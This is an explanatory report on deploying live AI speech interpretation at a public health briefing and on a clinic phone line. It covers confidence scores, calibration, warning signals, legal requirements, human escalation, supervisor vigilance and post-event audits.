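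*Strategies in a corpus of simultaneous interpreting* (Dayter, 2020) examines 360 random fragments of professional interpreting between Russian and English. Omissions accounted for 20% of the entries and incorrect renderings for only 1.7%. The interpreter waited to hear more before committing in 7% and stalled with vague words in 1.5%. Dayter's list of eight strategies, compiled from textbooks and earlier research, doesn't include admitting doubt to the audience. Dayter suspects that these interpreters cared more about smooth delivery than about conveying all the content.

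*A corpus-driven analysis of uncertainty and uncertainty management* found that when expert interpreters at the Chinese premier's press conferences were unsure, they added explanations and reworded phrases more often than they cut or simplified. They also paused, sometimes because they doubted the speaker's logic and sometimes to find a word, so a listener who took every pause as a warning would often be wrong.

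### Where a machine's confidence comes from

A speech recogniser can give each word a score between 0 and 1, based on the probability it assigned to that word. If the official mumbles the date, "fifteenth" might score 0.6. But a word that the recogniser drops has no score. If it drops the "not" in "should not take the second dose", every remaining word may still score highly.

For the translation step, quality estimation uses a separate model that reads the transcript and the translation and predicts how good the translation is, without a correct version to compare it with. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) describes a model that also predicts how far off its own score may be, since a high score with very low confidence is best ignored. Another version can estimate quality partway through its computation, which could save time during a live event. But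 if the transcript contains the wrong date, a faithful translation will still score well.

Software can also compare several versions of the same sentence and treat disagreement as a warning. The European Parliament data suggest that this would work with human interpreters. There was only one case where the French and Italian interpreters both gave a wrong number, and in most cases where one did, the other had it right. Machines' errors may be less independent. Four of the five systems in Ding's test mistook "march" for the month, so comparing those four would have found nothing wrong.

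Designers can also ask a language model how sure it is, or judge its confidence from its wording. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) shows how this can fail. When asked how to bring on a sneeze, a model consistently chose the right answer, but the answer got a low confidence score because the model used phrases such as "I think".

### Checking the scores against the facts

A confidence score of 0.9 is accurate only if about 90% of the output with that score is right. This match between stated confidence and actual results is called calibration. To measure it, the health department could run its system on recordings of old briefings, have a bilingual reviewer mark each segment right or wrong, and then group the segments by the system's stated confidence. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 segments.

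| Stated confidence | Segments | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |

This system is overconfident at every level. The usual summary, called the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives more weight to the larger groups:

(600 × 5 + 300 × 10 + 100 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 7 points

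The department could remove much of this bias by displaying 90% whenever the system reports 95%, and so on down the table. But to be useful, the scores also have to be lower for wrong segments than for right ones. Since 800 of the 1,000 segments were right, a system that gave every segment a score of 80% would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its scores to find the 200 wrong ones.

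In recent tests, speech recognisers' confidence scores were only moderately reliable for detecting errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran 90 English recordings through nine recognisers and flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The table shows five of the nine recognisers.

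| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average confidence | Best threshold | Flagged words that were wrong | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 92% | 0.55 | 46% | 36% |
| Whisper | 8% | 94% | 0.70 | 48% | 54% |
| IBM | 15% | 87% | 0.77 | 52% | 60% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 95% | 0.87 | 49% | 64% |
| Google | 24% | 94% | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |

About half of the flags were false alarms, and the flags missed about half of the errors. These figures make the flags look better than they are, because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript after they knew where its errors were, and left out the 7,489 words that the recognisers had dropped. Google's recogniser was 94% confident on average while making about 24 errors per 100 words. Earlier research they cite suggests that confidence scores get less accurate as transcripts get worse, so a supervisor would have the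 least reliable guidance when the sound was bad.

For translation, *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) describes training language models so that their scores better reflect the quality of their translations. The correlation between the two rose from about 51.5 to 54.0, on a scale where 100 would mean the scores ranked every translation correctly. Using a model almost twice as large made little difference. The translations were of written text, and neither set of results covers the full process of translating one spoken language into another, where a translation score would also have to account for errors in the transcript.

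### Setting a threshold

Fantinuoli's sample instruction has the system hedge or omit words when recognition confidence falls below 0.75 or estimated translation quality falls below 0.6, but those thresholds need calibrating for each setting.

The best threshold differs among the nine recognisers. A threshold of 0.75 is well above the best setting for AssemblyAI, so it would produce many extra false alarms. It is well below the best setting for Google, so it would miss errors that a higher threshold would catch. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) describes captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students that use a much higher threshold, marking any word that scores below 0.995.

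Even with a well-chosen threshold, a hedge could be false or meaningless. The interpreter who says "about 170,000" knows roughly how large the number was, so her approximation is true. A recogniser that can't distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty" has no reliable estimate of the size, and "approximately fifty" is false if the official said fifteen. Hedging doesn't work for names either, since "approximately hepatitis" means nothing.

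Leaving out the doubtful words can be worse. If the low-scoring word is "not", omitting it turns a warning against taking a second dose into advice to take it. It would be safer to drop the entire statement and tell listeners that something is missing, as captioners already do when they show "(…)" for a cut.

### Thirty-eight warnings in an hour

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when serious errors are rare. If 10 of the briefing's 312 segments are seriously wrong, a detector that catches 80% of them flags 8. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 302 segments, it adds about 30 false alarms. The total is about 38 flags, or one every 95 seconds, and only about one in five is correct.

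| Seriously wrong segments | Share of good segments wrongly flagged | Total flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| 10 | 5% | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| 10 | 1% | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 40 | 10% | 59 | 32 | 54% |

The last row has the same detector as the first but a worse translation, and its flags are more than twice as likely to be correct. If the health department moved to a more accurate translation system but kept the old detector, a larger share of the warnings would be false, and people might start to ignore them.

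The 38 flags are still useful to someone who can check them. In this example, a flagged segment has a 21% chance of being seriously wrong, compared with 0.7% for an unflagged one. A bilingual supervisor could find eight of the ten errors by checking 38 segments instead of 312. Listeners who don't know the official's language can't check any of them, and 30 of the flags would cast doubt on good sentences.

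The department could raise fewer flags by flagging only the content that matters most. Briva-Iglesias recommends that health care systems flag uncertainty about medication, dosage, negation and time. Suppose 40 of the 312 segments contain such items, including five of the ten that are seriously wrong. The same detector would then raise seven or eight flags in the hour, and about half would be right. The other five errors would go out with no warning, so the department has to be confident that they matter less.

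### What people do with warnings

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether marking uncertain words helps. Thirty-six German speakers corrected transcripts while listening to the recording, which they couldn't replay. Without any marks, they removed 47% of the errors. They removed 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words and 45% when it underlined between 13% and 21%, but these differences were too small to be meaningful. When about 4% of the words were underlined, people were more likely to change marked words than unmarked ones, so the marks drew their attention without improving the result. The participants could hear the original in their own language, which most of the briefing's audience can't.

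Earlier caption studies summarised by Kuhn and colleagues are no more encouraging. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers liked the idea of confidence marks but, after trying them, found them neither useful nor disruptive, and some ended up preferring plain captions. One study instead highlighted words that were probably correct, which improved readers' confidence and comprehension, but other studies of coloured text found no significant benefit.

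Warnings about translation quality had better results in *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), which tested 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of them faulty, and decided whether each translation was safe to give to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They then decided again with one of four kinds of help.

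| Help provided | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong | Helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Machine translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Questions answered from both versions | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

Everything except the highlights improved people's decisions significantly. In the most successful kind of help, software wrote questions about the English sentence and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. For the dose warning, a question about the earliest date would produce "the fifteenth" and "the fifth", a mismatch anyone could see. People rated the written assessments just as helpful, but these more often led people to abandon a correct decision.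 Overall, people were still better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

The participants could read the original, so they were in the official's position, not the listeners'. Ki and colleagues point out that translating back into English would not suit people who know only the language of the translation. The task also took about 45 seconds per sentence, which is roughly the length of four segments of the briefing. This kind of help might suit a supervisor who speaks only the official's language, if software picks out a few sentences to check.

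Spoken hedges are harder to assess. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 218 people who managed a fictional budget for salting icy roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $3,000. Some people saw the forecast only as a graph, while others also got it in writing or from a synthetic voice, with hedges such as "could potentially". The voice slowed and dropped slightly in pitch on those hedges, yet people who heard it took more risks. People who read the written forecast were less confident in their decisions. No group heard a forecast without hedges, so the experiment can't show whether spoken hedges are better than none. The hedges were also about the weather, whereas a listener at the briefing would need to know that the translation was in doubt.

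### A standing notice or a mark on one sentence

Many products carry a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a notice with highlighting the words the model was least certain about. Four hundred people answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then again after seeing advice from a language model, some of which was wrong.

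The notice was the only measure that improved people's judgement about when to follow the advice, and it did so only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on how much people relied on the advice, and it lowered their opinion of the advice. In general, the measures made people follow both bad and good advice less often. Bo and colleagues note that a model's uncertainty about a word isn't the same as uncertainty about the meaning, and that readers may not know this.

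The notice's advantage may not carry over to the briefing, because people who distrusted the model's advice on a logic question could work out the answer themselves, while a listener who distrusts the Romanian voice has nothing else to rely on.

A notice is more useful if listeners can act on it. The department could announce, "This is an automatic translation. Please check all doses and dates on the printed sheet." This takes about seven seconds to say and also covers errors that the detector rated as high-confidence. Signals for individual sentences can then cover what the sheet doesn't, such as an official's answer to a reporter.

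### Different signals for listeners, speakers and supervisors

The supervisor should get the most signals, because a missed error usually does more harm than a few seconds spent on a false alarm. If each of the 38 flags took 20 seconds to check, checking them all would take about 13 minutes of the hour. The screen should show the transcript, the translation and the reason for the flag, such as "number differs", because the supervisor can't tell where to look from a score of 0.6 alone. The department needs to set rules beforehand for what the supervisor does about a confirmed error.

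Unlike listeners and supervisors, the official can rephrase the sentence. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, built a translation system for people who don't know the language they are translating into. It marks the words in the user's sentence that it may have mistranslated, so the user can step in. It finds these words by measuring how much the probabilities of the translated words shift when the representation of each original word changes slightly. This detected mistranslations better than the traditional method of matching each translated word to an original one.

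A screen on the official's lectern could do the same by underlining "fifteenth" when the date is in doubt. An official looking down at 38 underlined words in an hour would probably lose track of what they were saying, so the screen should show only doses, ages and dates, preferably at a pause. In a conversation through an interpreting system, each speaker could see these marks before the other person replies.

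Listeners should get the fewest signals, and only ones they can use. Captions could mark a doubtful figure with a dotted underline, since people in the research that Kuhn and colleagues review preferred underlining and changes in font weight. People who are only listening need a spoken warning, such as "Translation unclear: please check the date on the printed sheet." The department should test both with real audiences, because none of these experiments tested a warning during live interpreting.

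### Whose doubt the audience hears

The main objection to spoken signals is that a hedge such as "approximately" can make the official sound unsure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, and are more likely to hedge when the consequences are serious. A listener could therefore easily mistake a machine's "approximately" for an official's tact about bad news.

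The operator should ban the translation system's own hedges from the translated sentence, and use a different voice or a short tone so listeners can tell that a warning comes from the system. *U-Lens* (2026), a review and design of ways to show uncertainty in long AI answers, reports that researchers have studied the choice of whose perspective a hedge expresses.

Leaving out the speaker's own hedges also misreports the speaker. In one of Dayter's examples, a Russian speaker said that, "as I understand", no social event was planned, but the interpreter said only that "there is not going to be a special event". Dayter found that interpreters also dropped words expressing certainty and likelihood. If the official says that a vaccine will "probably" arrive in March and the system drops "probably", listeners hear a promise instead of a forecast. Fantinuoli wants systems to mark the speaker's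 hedges and to avoid commitments that the evidence doesn't support. A translation system should therefore keep the official's "probably" in the sentence and put any warning about the translation's reliability outside it.

The clinic's voice agent isn't relaying someone else's words, so it can express doubt as its own. But callers could take a vague "I think you should fast for twelve hours" for politeness, and it doesn't tell them how to resolve the doubt. The agent should say exactly what it is unsure of and how to settle it, for example, "I'm not certain which blood test you mean. Could you spell the name?" If it is unsure about the clinic's instructions, asking the caller won't help, and the agent should say that a nurse needs to confirm the answer.

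## Deciding where live AI may run and when a human takes over

A clinic's voice agent can't promise that a nurse will confirm an answer unless a nurse is available to take the call. The operator therefore has to arrange escalation before the session starts. Escalation means transferring control or a decision from the live system to a person. The operator also has to decide whether AI should do the job at all.

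### Rules that limit who hears it

WHO's departments asked its interpreters about AI because they wanted to keep meetings multilingual when money was short. The interpreters tested Wordly, and only one interpretation in 90 passed. They concluded that AI interpreting wasn't fit for meetings with outsiders. Staff could use it among themselves, but the interpreters recommended having someone present who understood the languages. They also asked for recordings of these meetings to monitor quality.

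WHO's staff guidance, in an entry dated 19 January 2026, still limits AI interpreting to internal meetings (WHO, 2026). The meeting must use a tool for which WHO has an enterprise agreement, and the host must give a disclaimer. WHO says AI interpreting carries risks because of "its simultaneous nature without human review". Its translation team must approve machine translations of official communications and publications, but nobody can approve live interpreting in advance, so WHO restricts who hears it.

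Whether an event is internal is only a rough guide to how much harm an error could do. At a staff meeting, colleagues can ask each other about an odd sentence, and an error doesn't go out as WHO's public position. But the staff might be deciding where to send a vaccine, and a public event might consist of speeches of thanks.

Vlachopoulos (2026), in *The Loop We Didn't Choose*, reports that the American Translators Association and the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators recommend human review of all AI-generated translations for accuracy and completeness. A court can follow that advice for a written statement, but following it for live testimony would make everyone wait, so the advice effectively rules out unreviewed AI for witnesses.

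American health care is less consistent. Neither federal nor Californian rules recognise AI as a substitute for a qualified medical interpreter, according to *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026). Asian Health Services, which treats more than 50,000 patients in Oakland, is trying AI for written translation but leaves all interpreting to people. Yet customers of the start-up Opalite Health use its AI interpreter in clinical discussions.

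### A rule about text, applied to speech

The most specific American rule comes from the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, current to 20 July 2026) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, non-literal or technical. Instructions about a vaccine dose would clearly qualify. State health departments must also comply, according to *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, the federal health department's enforcement office.

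A federal court struck down parts of the regulations in October 2025. In June 2026 HHS said that the ruling affected only provisions on gender identity and that it would keep enforcing the protections for national origin, which include language.

A new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on which language access in health care rests, could matter more. Under the rule, HHS will no longer treat a policy as discriminatory just because it disadvantages one group in practice, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The regulations on interpreters and translators state directly what a clinic must do, so a patient may not need to prove disparate impact to show a breach. But enforcement could still weaken.

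It isn't clear how the review requirement applies to speech. The Office for Civil Rights defines machine translation as "text based", and the regulations separately require the clinic to offer a qualified interpreter, meaning someone with proven command of both languages who follows interpreters' ethical principles. On this reading, an AI voice doesn't need review, but it doesn't count as a qualified interpreter either. Patients can refuse language assistance, so a clinic that has genuinely offered an interpreter might argue that the patient can choose the AI voice instead.

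A lawyer could also argue that a chain of models does produce a machine translation, because it translates a written transcript before the voice reads out the result. A qualified translator would then have to review anything critical, but the patient would hear the translation before anyone could review it. Either way, the regulations leave little room for an AI voice to explain doses with no person involved.

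They are more flexible in emergencies. The HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the example of a paramedic who uses machine translation while looking for an interpreter. A qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable, which for speech would require a recording. A bystander or even a child may interpret for a short time, as long as the qualified interpreter who arrives "confirms or supplements the initial communications". The same duty would be sensible for anyone who takes over from an AI system.

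The regulations don't define a critical conversation. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, points out that each health system has to decide for itself when it needs a certified interpreter.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and that requirement hasn't taken effect yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, it will now apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

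The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, understand its limits, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

A supervisor of live speech can override what comes next, but listeners have already heard the last sentence. Stopping the speech can also be unsafe. If an official is listing the people who should not have a second dose and the supervisor stops the voice halfway through, some listeners will wrongly conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

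Much live output may never count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) places court transcription outside that class, even when the system works from live audio. The Commission accepts that transcription errors could affect people's fundamental rights, but reasons that the software only records what people say and isn't intended to help the judge research or interpret the facts and the law. Chatbots that tell visitors to a court's website about deadlines and documents are also outside the class.

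By similar reasoning, the requirement might not apply to the clinic's agent if it only gives out information. If it decided which emergency patients to treat first, it would be high-risk, because Annex III lists emergency triage. An AI court interpreter is harder to classify. It does more than transcribe, since it chooses the words the judge hears, but nobody intends it to help the judge weigh the testimony.

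### Compared with having no interpreter

In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that routine use of AI would normalize a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak English. She imagines a patient who describes chest tightness with an idiom. A human interpreter could ask what the patient means, but the system translates the idiom as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor decides that tests can wait.

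Lopez Vera deliberately leaves aside whether AI is better than no interpreting. Contra Costa Health, a county health system in California with 11 full-time interpreters, has to face that question. Staff told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients speak languages that neither they nor the telephone service can cover. The county requires a human in the loop for direct communication with patients, but gives clinicians some discretion in emergencies when no interpreter is available.

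The case for AI is much stronger there than in a clinic that could call a Spanish interpreter for $2 to $5 a minute, the usual range Haynes found for telephone interpreting. A clinic that never tries to find an interpreter can always claim that AI was better than nothing, so the operator should record whom it tried to hire and when.

For a press briefing, the most relevant evidence is a Japanese study by Matsushita, which Vlachopoulos summarises. Fifty-six journalists followed a press conference on climate policy through either a human interpreter or an AI system, then took a comprehension test. Those who heard the human interpreter averaged 4.5 out of 10, and those who heard the AI averaged 3.7. The AI group did better on two questions, possibly because the system's literal repetition of keywords helped them remember. A journalist with only the AI version would learn a fair amount, but the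 scores don't measure how many people came away with a dangerous misunderstanding.

The operator can also decide separately for each part of a session. The table shows a proposed division for the health briefing and the clinic's phone line.

| Part of the session | Who speaks to the audience | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome and thanks | AI | A supervisor listens |
| Prepared statement on doses and dates | A synthetic voice reading a translation made in advance | A qualified translator has checked the text |
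| Reporters' questions about doses | A human interpreter | If none is available, the department answers in writing |
| Booking an appointment | The clinic's agent | The caller confirms the details |
| Fasting before a blood test | The clinic's agent, using approved wording | A nurse takes any question that the wording doesn't cover |
| Symptoms, changes of medicine, consent | A nurse, with an interpreter if needed | The agent transfers the call without answering |

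The department avoids the problem for the prepared statement by not translating it live. Its translator can check every dose the day before, and the voice then only has to keep pace with the official. If the official departs from the script, a supervisor has to notice and switch to an interpreter or live AI translation.

### Signal lamps and booth partners

Interpreters rarely work without someone nearby who can help them or stop the speaker. At the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, which opened in November 1945 and was the first large test of simultaneous interpreting, a monitor sat beside the interpreters, followed their work and controlled two lamps that speakers could see. The monitor used a yellow lamp to tell the speaker to slow down and a red one to tell the speaker to stop, for instance because an interpreter had missed something or the equipment had failed. The monitor could also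 replace an interpreter who was struggling.

The lamps worked because the court had agreed to obey them. They also slowed proceedings, because the court asked people to speak at about 60 words a minute. At that pace, the hour-long briefing would last two hours and ten minutes.

Conference interpreters now usually work in pairs and swap about every half hour. The one who isn't speaking can write down figures and names or look up a term. Swapping protects quality as well as comfort. In a small 1998 pilot study by Barbara Moser-Mercer and colleagues, interpreters who worked longer than half an hour made more errors of meaning but didn't seem to notice.

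Sign language teams define the partner's job more explicitly. While one interpreter works, the other follows both the speaker and the interpretation and supplies anything missing. They agree beforehand how the partner will offer help, so that a correction doesn't distract the person interpreting.

In some depositions and arbitrations, one side hires a check interpreter to listen to the official one. If she hears an error, she tells the lawyer who hired her, and the lawyer can object. The official interpreter may accept the correction or defend her version, and the judge or arbitrator can settle the dispute. This gives both sides some protection, but it is slow, and a lawyer may object for tactical reasons.

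Interpreters can also report that the conditions make accurate work impossible. In 2022, interpreters at the European Parliament refused for months to interpret speakers on video link because they considered the sound inadequate and a danger to their hearing. An AI system won't object to bad sound, so the operator has to assign someone to judge it and give that person the authority to object.

### A ladder for the briefing

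The health department could turn these practices into six responses, with the mildest first. The triggers below are proposals that the department would need to rehearse. The supervisor is bilingual and hears both the official and the translation.

| Response | Trigger | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the official to repeat | A dose, age or date was unclear, or differs in the translation | Supervisor |
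| Ask the official to slow down | The voice falls more than eight seconds behind | Supervisor |
| Warn listeners | A dose, age or date is still in doubt ten seconds later | Supervisor, using prepared wording |
| Switch to text | The voice garbles words that are correct on the screen | Supervisor |
| Bring in a human interpreter | Two critical errors within ten minutes, or an unscripted answer about doses | Supervisor |
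| Stop the AI output | The errors continue and no interpreter is available | Supervisor; only the department's named decision-maker may restart it |

The supervisor can skip steps on the ladder. If the voice tells parents to give a child three times the right dose, she should mute it immediately and then correct the error. She needs to be able to do this without asking anyone, because the voice would say another 22 words during a ten-second discussion. Restarting is less urgent and easier to get wrong, so it can wait for the person who approved the use of AI.

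The first two steps depend on the official, who should practise with the lamps beforehand. When the lamp signals for a repeat, the official should rephrase the fact, for example as "the fifteenth, one-five, of March", because a recogniser that got "fifteenth" wrong once might easily do so again.

Text helps only with some faults. Captions from the same translation model will contain the same wrong date as the voice, and they won't help listeners who can't see or read them. But if the official is repeating something from the prepared statement, the department can show the translation its translator has already checked.

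How often the threshold of two critical errors in ten minutes triggers a handover depends on the system's error rate. If the hour is divided into six ten-minute periods, errors come at random, and the supervisor catches them all, a system that averages one critical error an hour would trigger a handover in about 7% of briefings. The figure would be 43% at three errors an hour and 98% at ten. Those results are reasonable if an interpreter is available, but if the department expects three errors an hour, it should hire the interpreter for the whole session.

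On the clinic's phone line, the agent can ask the caller to repeat a word, offer to text the approved instructions, or transfer the call. It should transfer the call immediately if the caller asks for a person, describes an urgent symptom, or questions an answer twice. A nurse may not be available at night, so the agent should then give the number of an out-of-hours service instead of promising a transfer.

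### Twenty seconds without an interpreter

Several companies now sell AI interpreting with human backup. Haynes lists LanguageLine, a large interpreting company whose automated interpreter can hand a conversation over to a human, and No Barrier, a start-up that offers the same option and serves more than 150 sites in 12 states. Opalite sorts conversations into low, medium and high risk and flags the medium- and high-risk ones for human review. Staff can watch its translations and correct them as they happen.

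These descriptions rely heavily on the companies' own accounts, and Haynes gives no takeover times for any of the services. A buyer can't tell from them how long a patient waits for the interpreter, or whether the AI voice keeps talking during the wait.

Figures from other fields give only a rough idea of how long a handover to a human takes. American rules have long required video relay services, which connect deaf callers to sign language interpreters, to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers facing no emergency took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car. An interpreter may need longer than a driver because she has to work out what the official is talking about as well as find the right button.

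If the handover at the briefing takes 20 seconds, the audience misses about 43 words at the official's pace, or nearly two segments, in addition to any faulty words that got through before the supervisor muted the voice. An interpreter who was already listening might start within three seconds, and the audience would miss only about seven words. With a two-minute wait, the audience would miss 260 words, more than ten segments.

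The department's better choice during the gap is to turn on the red lamp and have the official wait. Leaving the AI voice on would let listeners hear 43 words from a system that the supervisor has just judged unreliable, and muting it would make them miss those words. Waiting delays everyone by 20 seconds, but listeners get the whole statement.

The interpreter should first tell listeners that a person has taken over, then confirm or correct the last important fact. To do that, she needs the disputed sentence, the list of names and terms, and the official's own words rather than the AI transcript. A nurse who takes over a call from the clinic's agent should also ask the caller which blood test the doctor ordered, even if the agent's summary includes one.

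At a single briefing in one language, an interpreter who is already in the room can usually just interpret. Keeping her in reserve makes more sense if she can cover several sessions. Suppose one Spanish interpreter stands by for four meetings, each of which needs her for five minutes an hour at unpredictable times. The operator saves most of the cost of four interpreters, but when one meeting needs her, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of the other three does too, and the request may have to wait.

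### When the supervisor stops noticing

The ladder depends on a supervisor who is paying attention, and people are poor at watching for rare faults. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

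People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The supervisor of an AI interpreter could therefore miss a larger share of its errors as it becomes more accurate and makes fewer of them.

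That doesn't make the better system more dangerous overall. If the same miss rates applied to the briefing's 312 segments, a system with serious errors in 10% of segments would make about 31 errors, and the supervisor would miss five. With errors in 1% of segments, she would miss about one of three. The miss rates come from looking at pictures, so they are only illustrative. They also assume that the supervisor is trying to catch errors. After 20 faultless briefings, she may answer email instead of listening.

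A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people are much worse at monitoring an automatic system when they have other tasks. Participants used a flight simulation while an automatic system checked the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. When the system was consistently reliable, they caught only about a third of its failures, while people who only had to monitor it caught nearly all of them. The briefing's supervisor should therefore not also run the microphones or look after reporters.

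Having no supervisor is worse than having a bored one. Vlachopoulos describes broadcasts whose automatic captions carried the wrong conversations or conveyed only 16% of what people said, with nobody there to catch the problem. He also doubts that interpreting skill alone makes someone a good supervisor. Interpreters would need to practise listening for machine errors that sound fluent and deciding quickly whether to intervene.

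The department can have two supervisors swap every half hour, as interpreters do. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance didn't decline. Flags from the checking software would also keep supervisors busy, although most will be false alarms. A supervisor who checks only flagged output will also miss any errors the software missed.

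Planted errors are another safeguard. Airport security systems sometimes add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tell the screener it was a test. The department could put six wrong dates or doses into the supervisor's feed during the hour, while the audience hears the correct version. An alarm about a planted error must not mute the real voice. The supervisor would encounter errors more often, and over ten briefings the department could measure what share of the 60 planted errors she catches.

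Measurements like that would also help with a problem in the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. A supervisor can sincerely say she knows about the bias and still miss half the planted errors.

A supervisor without real authority may be there mainly to take the blame. Vlachopoulos borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people who bear the consequences of a system failure they had little control over. The department should hold the supervisor responsible for using the ladder, but not for words that went out before she could react. It also shouldn't penalise her for stopping the voice if the translation later proves correct.

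The department can avoid some of this by scheduling the handover instead of waiting for a failure. Two interpreters could take turns supervising the AI during the prepared statement, then interpret the reporters' questions themselves. They would know the subject by then, and an interpreter who is about to take over has a good reason to keep listening. If the AI voice failed during the statement, one of them could start interpreting within a few seconds.

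## Auditing recordings after the event

Even an attentive supervisor misses some errors. To find them, the health department needs an audit, a systematic comparison of the recorded output with what the official said.

### What to record

An audit needs a recording of what listeners heard, because the system's transcript can differ from it, as WHO found when it tested Wordly. For each speech in that test, an intern prepared a file with the original audio, the output audio and a grading form containing both texts. The health department needs a similar file for each language, plus a record of what the system and the supervisor did during the session.

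| What to keep | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The official's voice, straight from the microphone | What the official said, whatever the speech recogniser heard |
| The output as listeners received it, including silences | Which words the connection dropped or the supervisor muted |
| Every version of the captions | Which errors viewers saw before the text changed |
| Times for all of these, from a single clock | How far the output lagged and how long an error stood |
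| Model version, language settings and list of names | Whether an update or a wrong setting caused an error |
| Confidence scores and alarms | Whether the software suspected the segment, and why |
| Every intervention | Which errors the supervisor caught, and how fast |

The department should record the output from a listener's earphone feed or app, because a recording made on the vendor's servers would miss a fault in the connection. The clinic should also keep a copy of the leaflet passage its agent was using, since someone may edit the leaflet before the audit.

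Auditors will want a written transcript of the recording, but they have to correct it first. In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026), software transcribed recordings of interpreters, and editors corrected the transcripts before anyone graded the interpreting. Otherwise, a grader could blame the interpreter for a transcription error.

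WHO used speeches that were already public, so confidentiality wasn't a problem. The clinic's calls are private, and the law on recording them varies. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded, and European data protection law sets stricter conditions for health information than for most other personal data. An American clinic covered by the health privacy law HIPAA generally also needs a contract with any outside company that handles patient information for it, including one whose AI model grades the recordings.

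The agent should say at the start of the call that the clinic is recording and why. A caller who objects should go straight to a nurse, because nobody could later check what the agent said on an unrecorded call. Every call the agent handles is then recorded, so the audit doesn't leave out the more cautious callers. The clinic should limit who can listen and set a date for deleting the audio. It can keep the completed audit forms longer if they don't identify the caller.

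### The UK's review of 78,000 captions

British broadcasters greatly increased their live subtitling after 2005, but complaints about its quality persisted. The communications regulator, Ofcom, announced a two-year measurement programme in *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* (2013). Every six months, Ofcom would choose samples from news, entertainment and chat shows. Broadcasters would then score their own subtitles with the NER model and measure their speed and delay, and researchers at the University of Roehampton would check the results.

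Several broadcasters objected. BT thought Ofcom should do the measuring itself, but Ofcom answered that senior staff were more likely to pay attention to reports if broadcasters were responsible for them. The BBC suggested a single service for complaints instead. Ofcom favoured making complaints easier but didn't accept them as a substitute for measurement. It also conceded that its small "dipstick" samples would not represent all output.

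According to *Accessing communication* (Romero-Fresco, 2016), the review eventually covered 78,000 subtitles in 300 programmes, the largest such analysis at the time. Respeakers produced most of the subtitles. The average accuracy rate was 98.4%, just above the pass mark, according to *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023).

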